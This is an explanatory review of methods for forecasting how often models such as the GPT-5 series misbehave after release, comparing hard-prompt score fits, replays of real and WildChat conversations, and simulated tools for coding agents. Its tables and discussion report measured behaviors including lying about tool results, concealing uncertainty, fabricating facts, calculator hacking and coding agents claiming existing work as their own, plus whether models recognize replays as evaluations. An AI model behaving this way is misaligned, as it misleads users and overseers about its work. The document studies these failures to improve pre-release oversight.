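A developer can't rely on the slope to reveal a useless score, though. With only three releases, a score unrelated to the outcome will usually appear related to it. If the score and the outcome are independent and normally distributed, their correlation will be stronger than 0.7 in either direction about half the time, and stronger than 0.95 about a fifth of the time.

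So before using the fit, the developer needs to test its predictive validity, meaning how well the score forecasts outcomes for models not used in the fit. One way is to leave out each past release in turn, fit the line to the others, and forecast the outcome for the one left out. For hate, this gives the following results.

| Release left out | Slope from the other two | Forecast from the line | Geometric mean of the other two | Realized |
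|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 33.9 | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.26 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 0.013 | 20.8 | 17.8 |

The line predicts worse than the plain average all three times, once by a factor of more than a thousand. A line through two points is bound to be unstable, so the hard prompts may still be informative about hate, but these results show that a developer had no evidence, before GPT-5.4, that they were informative enough to use this way.

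A weaker test is whether the score and the rate move in the same direction. Across nine categories and three successive releases, scores on the hard prompts did so in 16 of 27 cases. (Williams and colleagues count the three ties for extremism as wrong.) In all eight categories other than extremism, the scores got worse from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and improved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The deployment rates did not all move together, and the scores matched their direction in only 9 of these 16 cases. Something common to the tests, such as how OpenAI selected the prompts or how strictly each model refuses, may have moved all the scores at once.

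### Evidence from other benchmarks

Other researchers have had more models to study, but few have had deployment outcomes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models from six families, including Llama and Qwen. They examined whether scores on popular common-sense tests predict performance on eight other tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm and tracking a story character's false beliefs. They fitted the relation on five families and used it to forecast the sixth family's performance.

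$R^2$ measures how well the forecasts did. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than predicting the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. For accuracy on false beliefs, a forecast that used only model size and three unrelated benchmarks had an $R^2$ of about −0.28, and adding the common-sense scores raised it to 0.48. The same addition raised $R^2$ from 0.04 to 0.45 on a task about physically implausible stories. On the sarcasm task and a task about speakers' emotions, every version of the forecast had a negative $R^2$, so a developer would have done better to ignore the scores and predict the average outcome.

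Gevers and Daelemans compared four benchmarks with cleaned-up or reworded versions and found that the changes did not generally improve prediction. The clearest difference was in one benchmark whose original version had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, compared with only 0.35 for the reworded version. The eight tasks are themselves tests, one of them with just 31 items, so the study doesn't directly measure how well scores predict real use. Forecasting an unfamiliar model family is also probably harder than forecasting a developer's own next model. Still, the study shows that the same set of scores can be useful for predicting one outcome and misleading for another, so a developer has to check each category separately.

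Progress over time can make a score look more predictive than it is, because two quantities that both improve with each generation will correlate even if they are unrelated among models of the same age. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks had in common, and release date alone explained about half of the variation in that factor. Zhu also predicted each of the four benchmarks of paid professional and agentic work from the other eleven. Using several factors instead of one reduced the squared error by only 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, and with some prediction methods the advantage reversed. The study didn't test whether the scores predict anything outside the benchmarks.

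A competition for AI agents that manage industrial equipment came a little closer to new conditions. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organizers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios that involved unfamiliar types of equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared the two sets of scores:

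| Track | Teams | Public average | Hidden average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.03 | 42.73 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.55 | 53.15 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the average public and hidden scores were nearly equal, but a team's public score did not predict its hidden score. In the planning track, public scores averaged 11.3 points higher than hidden scores, but the two sets of scores ranked teams in a reasonably similar order, so subtracting a constant from the public scores would have given a useful forecast. Comparing averages therefore provides no evidence for or against predictive validity.

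The execution result is weaker than it looks. A score based on 11 scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points, and the public leader's fall from 72.73% to 45.45% is a difference of only three scenarios. Noise that large would hide a real relation among 13 teams. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) put the 95% interval for the correlation at roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and call the result only suggestive. They propose judging benchmarks by whether rankings carry over to new scenarios of the same kind, to a different type of equipment, and to reworded requests, but they have not yet run these three tests. They say their worry about leaderboards would be justified only if the rank correlation fell below 0.85 in at least two of them.

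The evidence on outcomes in actual use comes mostly from individual cases. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) reviewed 28 deployments in fields such as education, healthcare, software and law. They describe three recurring problems: a convenient measure replaces the outcome that matters, short-term performance hides long-term effects, and a good average hides failures for particular groups. In one case, a healthcare algorithm used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for medical need and enrolled too few Black patients. In another, coding assistants that did well on standard tests produced security vulnerabilities in about 40% of their solutions. Because the review concentrates on failures, it can't show how often test scores predict outcomes well. They also argue that developers and researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent,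 which is consistent with how few of the other studies make such checks.

### Fits that ask less of the data

A developer with data from three releases can get more stable forecasts by estimating fewer parameters, but each way of doing so uses an assumption in place of the missing data.

An offset-only fit fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the multiplier, so it assumes that the deployment rate is proportional to the test score. For GPT-5.4, this would have worked better than the fitted line for sexual content, where it would have forecast 89 and the observed rate was 110.2. But a slope of 1 makes extrapolation even riskier, and the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing would have been 0.3.

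Pooling keeps a separate offset for each category but estimates one slope from all of them. Without extremism, there are 24 data points for estimating eight offsets and one slope. The shared slope is 0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.56, which is far narrower than the interval for hate alone. Pooling assumes that the slope relating test scores to deployment rates is the same in every category. The slopes fitted separately differ by no more than chance would produce, but with only three points per category, a real difference would be hard to detect.

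In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree more than those with the same label. OpenAI's sets share a format, which may be why their scores moved together while the deployment rates didn't. The shared format also means that 24 data points from three releases contain less information than 24 independent ones, so the true interval for the shared slope is wider than the calculated one.

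A monotone fit assumes only that a higher score never goes with a lower rate. The developer sorts past models by score and, wherever the rate falls as the score rises, replaces the conflicting rates with their average. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model with the lowest score also had the lowest rate, 13.2. The other two models' rates conflict, so the fit assigns both their average, 27.0. A new score below the old range gets the lowest fitted rate, so GPT-5.4's score of zero gives a forecast of 13.2, close to the realized 11.4. However, this fit can never forecast a rate outside the range of past rates. For hate, the forecast is 14.2, and no score could have raised it to the realized 39.0.

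The next table compares these methods on GPT-5.4. The typical error is the geometric mean of the multiplicative errors in the eight categories other than extremism. The first row contains the published forecasts. The other figures were recalculated from rounded data, with the outcomes already known.

| Method | Hate | Non-violent wrongdoing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate line for each category | 18.6 | 0.7 | 2.1x |
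| Offset only, slope fixed at 1 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 2.5x |
| Shared slope | 18.7 | 8.0 | 1.5x |
| Monotone fit | 14.2 | 13.2 | 1.6x |
| Average of past rates | 19.8 | 21.3 | 1.6x |
| Previous rate | 17.8 | 13.2 | 1.4x |
| Previous rate, adjusted with the shared slope | 22.4 | 5.4 | 1.3x |
| Realized | 39.0 | 11.4 | |

The average of past rates and the previous rate both do better than the separate lines, although neither uses test scores. Only the last method in the table does better than the previous rate. It multiplies GPT-5.2's deployment rate by the change in score raised to the power 0.23.

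One release is not enough to choose a method, but leaving out releases one at a time can provide further tests. Leaving out a model from the middle of the series lets the fit use data from later releases, so it is fairer to forecast each release only from earlier ones. With only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as data, the typical error for GPT-5.2 is 4.4x with separate lines, 1.5x with a shared slope, and 1.4x with the previous rate. Adjusting the previous rate with the shared slope, which helped for GPT-5.4, makes the forecast slightly worse here (1.45x against 1.40x). The hard prompts may add a little information beyond the previous release's rate, but two releases are too few to tell. OpenAI could have run this check before GPT-5.4 and seen that the separate lines forecast poorly.

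More releases would make the slope estimates more precise, but the number needed depends on how much the scores vary. If future models have similar scores and scatter similarly around the line, estimating the slope for hate to a standard error of 0.2 would take about eight releases. A developer could collect that many in little more than a year, given that OpenAI released the four models in this comparison within seven months. For harassment, where scores only ranged from 19.0% to 29.4%, the same precision would take about 190 releases.

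By then the oldest pairs may no longer be relevant. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which examines how well a new model's known benchmark scores predict its missing ones, identifies recent comparison data and the availability of similar models as two factors that make a score easier to predict. Borrowing data from other developers would provide more pairs sooner, but their scores can come from different prompts, graders and even versions of the benchmark, a problem the same paper points out for public scores.

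## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A fitted line's weak point is that it must convert a score on hard prompts into a rate in ordinary traffic, and three past releases are too few to estimate that conversion well. Deployment simulation avoids the conversion by using real conversations. The developer takes conversations that users had with the previous model, has the unreleased model write the next reply in each, and counts the misbehaviors. Williams and colleagues tried this on four GPT-5-series models and compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

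### The procedure

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discards everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
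4. The developer adds any important new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for every kind.
5. The share of replies that the grader flags for each kind is the forecast.
6. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a spreadsheet, got two unsatisfactory answers, and wrote an irritated third message. The prefix is the conversation up to and including that third message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in place of GPT-5.2's original. Williams and colleagues write this as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that replies on the left and the source of the prefixes on the right.

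The simulation covers only one reply. The prefix still contains GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and if GPT-5.4 had solved the spreadsheet problem right away, the user would never have sent the irritated message. The user also can't react to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, so Williams and colleagues kept the simpler one-reply version.

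### Why the simulated rate needs no conversion

With $w_k$ again for the share of traffic of each kind of conversation and $f_k$ for the failure rate on it, the simulated rate, the previous model's rate and the new model's realized rate are

$$\text{simulated} = \sum_k w_k^{\text{old}} f_k^{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{previous} = \sum_k w_k^{\text{old}} f_k^{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{realized} = \sum_k w_k^{\text{new}} f_k^{\text{new}}.$$

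A random sample of prefixes contains each kind of conversation in proportion to how often it occurs, so the developer doesn't have to define the kinds or estimate their shares. For example, a replay would count harassment from hard prompts and from ordinary conversations in the right proportions. The result is a rate per 100,000 turns from the same grader that will measure the outcome, so the developer can use it directly as a forecast.

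Replay works if users bring roughly the same mix of conversations to the new model as to the old one, and if the new model fails as often in the replay as it would in the product. A developer could instead skip the replay and forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did, which is the previous-rate baseline. In the formulas, both forecasts use the old mix of conversations and differ only in the failure rates. The replay therefore improves on the baseline only when the model's behavior has changed by more than the error the replay introduces.

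### Predicting the direction of change

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, and most of the rest were forms of deception. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data, so the study could forecast only three releases, which gave 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective.

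The simplest question for a release decision is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues answer it by comparing the old model's simulated rate with the new model's. In the nine categories of disallowed content that have hard prompts, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5x. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did in 7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

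With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for 12 of 13 runs from 64% to nearly 100%. Much of the gap between the simulation and the hard prompts also comes from extremism, where the hard-prompt scores were all zero and ties count as wrong. Without that category, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, or 17 and 16 of 24 if changes of every size count. Leaving extremism out is generous to the hard prompts, because returning zero for every model is a real shortcoming in a test. In the other categories, however, the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of change almost as often as the simulation.

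Restricting the count to large actual changes creates another problem, because before release a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts. In the published rates for disallowed content, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5x in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. For smaller predicted changes, it got the direction right in 10 of 15. A large predicted change is therefore decent evidence of direction, but not of size. For GPT-5.2, for example, the simulated rate of unsafe help with self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

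### Predicting the rate itself

Forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across the 60 pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.4's real rates varied so widely, from about 2 per 100,000 for remarks about being in an evaluation to 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts. With a range that wide, any forecast that puts the common categories high and the rare ones low will correlate strongly with the outcome. Recomputed from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline.

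The two are also close in accuracy. The table gives the typical error for the eight kinds of disallowed content used in the comparison of fitting methods.

| Release | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| All three | 1.6x | 1.5x |

GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently from GPT-5, so assuming no change gave poor forecasts. GPT-5.2's rates stayed closer to its predecessor's, and the replay added more error than it removed. For violent wrongdoing, for example, the replay forecast was 6.2 per 100,000, the previous rate was 19.7, and the realized rate was 24.9.

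Williams and colleagues had announced a formal test of whether the simulation would beat the previous rate for GPT-5.4 over all 20 categories. They scored each forecast $p$ by its average negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr],$$

where $K$ is the number of flagged turns among $N$. Lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

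They used a sign-flip test to judge the difference. If neither method were better, each category's difference could just as easily have favored the other method, so they recomputed the average difference for all $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of signs. In 66% of them, the average was at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed average (p = 0.66). This result did not support the study's primary hypothesis.

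Some of the individual forecasts, per 100,000 turns, show how mixed the results were:

| Category | Previous rate | Simulation | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
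| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that no forecast based on past rates could have predicted. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

The scoring rule gives common misbehaviors far more weight than rare ones. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which added about 40 times as much to its penalty as its forecast for extremism, which was too low by a factor of 3.5. Leaving out fabricated facts would give the simulation the better average score, while leaving out lying about tools instead would make its deficit against the previous rate two and a half times larger. On a multiplicative scale that counts every category equally, the typical error was 1.75x for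 the simulation and 1.80x for the previous rate. On either measure, the data do not show which method forecasts better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer to the true rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5x, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This difference matters because developers most need to know about large changes. However, the grouping itself favors the simulation in the 11 categories, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least 1.5x there and so is easy to beat.

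Before release, the developer could have looked for categories where the simulated rate differed from the previous model's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. GPT-5.4 had eight such categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, but in the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) it rose when the simulation implied a fall. For harassment, the error came from comparing a simulated rate with a real one. The simulated rate for GPT-5.2 had also been too low, at 37.6 when the real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, so comparing the two simulated rates would have predicted almost no change, which is much closer to what happened.

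### Three versions of the GPT-5.4 forecast

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their predictions and tests before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues preregistered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay environment more realistic and preregistered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they made the later forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

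After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected the error in the hard-prompt forecasts mentioned earlier and a typo in the previous rate for fabricated facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version | Better than previous rate in | p | Better than hard prompts in | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
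| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The typing error explains almost all of the difference between the April and final results in the comparison against the previous rate. The wrong figure made the baseline appear to miss the realized 322.3 by a factor of 4.4, when it actually missed by a factor of 1.2.

The comparison with hard prompts is better supported. The final p-value means that 24 of the 512 possible combinations of signs across the nine categories were at least as favorable to the simulation as the real result. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The baseline was also weak, since the separate lines had done worse on GPT-5.4 than the plain average of past rates.

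Only the March forecasts were available to anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either baseline. OpenAI's summary describes the predictions as preregistered without mentioning the revision. The paper gives the full history, including a correction that weakened its main claim.

### Two sources of error

A simulated rate can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Once the model is out, the developer can separate the two by replaying it on its own traffic. For GPT-5.4,

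$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)},$$

where $r(5.4)$ is the realized rate. The left side is the full forecast error. The middle ratio holds the model and the environment fixed and changes only the prefixes, so it isolates the shift in conversations. In the last ratio the conversations come from the same deployment on both sides, and what remains is the mismatch between replay and product.

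The two errors can cancel out. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, a replay on the new model's own traffic gives 10, and the realized rate is 20. The old prefixes doubled the rate and the artificial environment halved it, so the forecast was exactly right. If the developer fixed only the environment, the old prefixes would still double the rate, the forecast would rise to 40, and the method would seem to have got worse. An accurate forecast in one release is therefore weak evidence that both parts of the simulation are sound.

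In GPT-5.4's case, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5x. They had expected the shift in conversations to matter more. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed.

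The largest miss was for calculator hacking, where the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the realized rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the change in conversations accounts for at most 2.5x of this gap, the environment accounts for at least 8x. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would then have produced the behavior at most about 4 times per 100,000 turns, compared with 35 in the real product. The behavior depends on the browser tool, so small differences in how the replay handled tools could plausibly have suppressed it. A developer who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the problem had nearly disappeared, but its rate then roughly tripled.

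The same behavior is also the method's best result in finding new kinds of failure, since the audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release. Forecasting places much stricter demands on the environment than auditing does, because a forecast needs the right number of examples, not just enough to notice a pattern.

Any mismatch caused by the model recognizing a replay as a test, and so behaving better than in real use, seems small. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of simulated ones and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations.

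The shift in conversations depends partly on the time window from which prefixes are drawn. Williams and colleagues used a long stretch of the previous deployment to cover seasonal variation. They later found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. This suggests that the most recent weeks would have been a better sample. The evidence is less clear because OpenAI made changes during each deployment, for example to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message).

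The developer can measure the prefix error only after release, because doing so requires traffic from the new model. They can measure the environment error at any time by replaying the old model on its own conversations and checking whether the simulated rate matches the real one.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the anonymized transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 of these chats. The resulting failure rates differed from real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about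 which of two models would misbehave more in a given category were correct 63.9% of the time.

WildChat conversations predict real failure rates better than one might expect given their age. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five models and 19 categories, reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates, with 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes at close to its real rate, even though the behavior didn't exist when people wrote those messages. The failure came from the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

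The method worked much less well for misbehavior connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll marked six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, and found errors about 37 times larger in them than in the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An auditor who used WildChat to estimate how often a coding agent misreports its work would be relying on conversations in which hardly any users asked for such work.

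Auditors usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. For the deception categories, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.5x when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1x when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's data, hiding the reasoning increased errors most for concealed uncertainty, where they were about three times larger. This makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without reading the reasoning that reveals them.

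Public prefixes also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehavior, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Neither ranking was checked against deployment outcomes, since no developer has the others' traffic. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models.

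### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests over a network, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. The developer usually can't recreate that state, and shouldn't connect an untested model to live systems because the evaluation could cause the damage it is meant to forecast.

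Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, and supplied the simulator with four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command can return the identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually execute commands
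- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about what guessing would give. Each of the aids they tested appeared to help by itself, and the gains added up.

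This is good evidence that the simulator no longer makes obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about the forecasts. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, and the team had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge (while also strengthening the judge). A judge can also miss a small difference that changes how often a rare misbehavior occurs. The more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and compare the misbehavior rates with the real ones. OpenAI says the rates agree "just about, within error bars".

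The sample included only tasks for which the full state of the code was available, and it came from employees of an AI company, who are not typical customers. The aids also become less useful as models change, because a new agent may take a very different path from the old one. The original run then contains few of the responses the new agent needs, and the simulator has to invent more of them.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5. Replaying internal coding tasks suggested that the new model would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4, such as by treating existing work as its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI rated nearly all of this misbehavior as low in severity and estimated a 0.01% rate at the second-highest severity level for both models. OpenAI's paper and system card do not compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates after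 release.

### Later releases and outside scrutiny

The GPT-5.5 card also included forecasts for ChatGPT, but described the method as experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". By July, OpenAI was more confident. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, by replaying conversations with GPT-5.5. It compares Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates instead of real ones, so that errors common to both simulations cancel out. The median environment error, measured by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, had fallen to 1.2x, and most of that was consistent with sampling noise.

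Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. At that threshold, up to one in ten unchanged categories will appear significant by chance, so either change could be a false alarm.

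According to the card, OpenAI could not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against GPT-5.5's real traffic because it had since changed the simulation so much that the numbers were no longer comparable. In April, OpenAI forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for Sol, while finding no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of that sixfold drop presumably comes from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades conversations. Improving the method between releases is sensible, but the developer can't score its earlier forecasts unless it also keeps the old simulation running long enough to compare them with real traffic. For these ChatGPT forecasts, GPT-5.4 was still the only release with both a blind forecast and a published outcome when the card appeared.

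OpenAI has continued to use replays to evaluate new models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from an analyst firm, reports that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results come from simulation, so the value of the comparison depends on the environment error being about the same for both models.

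Independent checks are scarce because only OpenAI can compare forecasts with ChatGPT's private traffic, and no other developer appears to have published a replication using its own traffic. Press coverage has tended to repeat the most favorable number. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says in its key points that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That percentage covers only large changes in disallowed content, where the simulation was correct on 12 of 13. Across all changes in the same categories, it was correct on 20 of 27, or 74%.

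## What matching the average removes and what it leaves

Deployment simulation produces a rate that needs no conversion, but its forecasts for OpenAI's models were usually too low. In the eight categories of disallowed content compared earlier, realized rates were on average 1.3 times the forecasts for GPT-5.1, 1.6 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.2 times for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues think their simulation has "some fixed bias term". The obvious remedy is an offset correction, where the developer multiplies the next forecast by the factor by which past forecasts fell short.

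Matching the average removes structural error only if the error is the same across models and categories. Error that differs between them remains, and an offset estimated from an unusual release can make the next forecast worse.

### Three parts of the squared error

Let $x_i$ be the forecast for case $i$ and $y_i$ the observed rate, where a case can be a category, a model or a kind of conversation. Their averages are $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, their standard deviations are $s_x$ and $s_y$, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(x_i - y_i)^2$.

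The average square of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. For the errors $x_i - y_i$, this gives

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar x - \bar y)^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2 r s_x s_y.$$

Adding and subtracting $r^2 s_y^2$ rearranges the last three terms:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar x - \bar y)^2 + (s_x - r s_y)^2 + (1 - r^2)\, s_y^2.$$

The term $(\bar x - \bar y)^2$ is the error from forecasts being too high or too low on average. Adding a constant to every forecast can reduce this term to zero, but it doesn't change $s_x$, $s_y$ or $r$, so the rest of the error stays the same.

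The term $(s_x - r s_y)^2$ comes from a wrong slope. The calibration slope is $r s_y / s_x$, so this term is zero when the slope is 1. A linear fit adjusts both the level and the slope, so it removes this error as well as the error in the average.

A straight-line correction cannot remove $(1 - r^2)\,s_y^2$, because shifting or stretching the forecasts leaves $r^2$ unchanged. To reduce this term, the developer needs to fit a curve or use additional information about the cases.

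The invented deployment from the first section shows all three parts. The observed rates were 30, 30, 50 and 90 per 100,000, and the developer's initial forecasts were 5, 5, 25 and 65. The MSE is 625, all of it from the average, so adding 25 to each forecast would make them all exact. Doubling the forecasts to 10, 10, 50 and 130 also matches the average, but it removes only 4% of the squared error, leaving an MSE of 600 that comes entirely from the slope. The forecasts in the "Weak" column of that example have an MSE of 100, all of it error that no straight line can remove.

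A developer who plans to multiply should therefore apply the formula to the logarithms of the rates, since multiplying a rate by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm. On this scale, the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 had an average error of 1.5x in the downward direction. The average accounts for 20% of the squared error, the slope for 13%, and the remaining 67% is beyond the reach of any straight line. Calculator hacking alone contributes 61% of the total. Without it, the shares are 20%, 5% and 75%. (These and the other corrections to OpenAI's forecasts below are arithmetic on published rates, not results that OpenAI reported.)

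These figures overstate how much an offset would help in practice, because they use the best constant, which a developer couldn't calculate without knowing GPT-5.4's outcomes. Even that constant would have left 80% of the squared error.

An offset also leaves rankings unchanged. The simulated rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 56.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 37.8 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Multiplying both simulated rates by the same number, or applying a linear fit with a positive slope, can bring their average closer to the real average, but GPT-5.2 will still appear to have the lower rate.

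### Correcting OpenAI's forecasts

In practice, the developer has to estimate the offset from earlier releases. The next table shows GPT-5.4's forecast multiplied by the geometric mean of the ratios of realized rate to forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Realized ÷ forecast, GPT-5.1 | Realized ÷ forecast, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 forecast | Corrected forecast | GPT-5.4 realized |
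|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.82 | 1.92 | 36.5 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.04 | 0.73 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 1.88 | 0.64 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 0.82 | 2.35 | 92.1 | 127.4 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.11 | 0.59 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Violence | 1.08 | 2.04 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 1.54 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
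| Violent wrongdoing | 1.38 | 4.02 | 15.9 | 37.4 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 3.85 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

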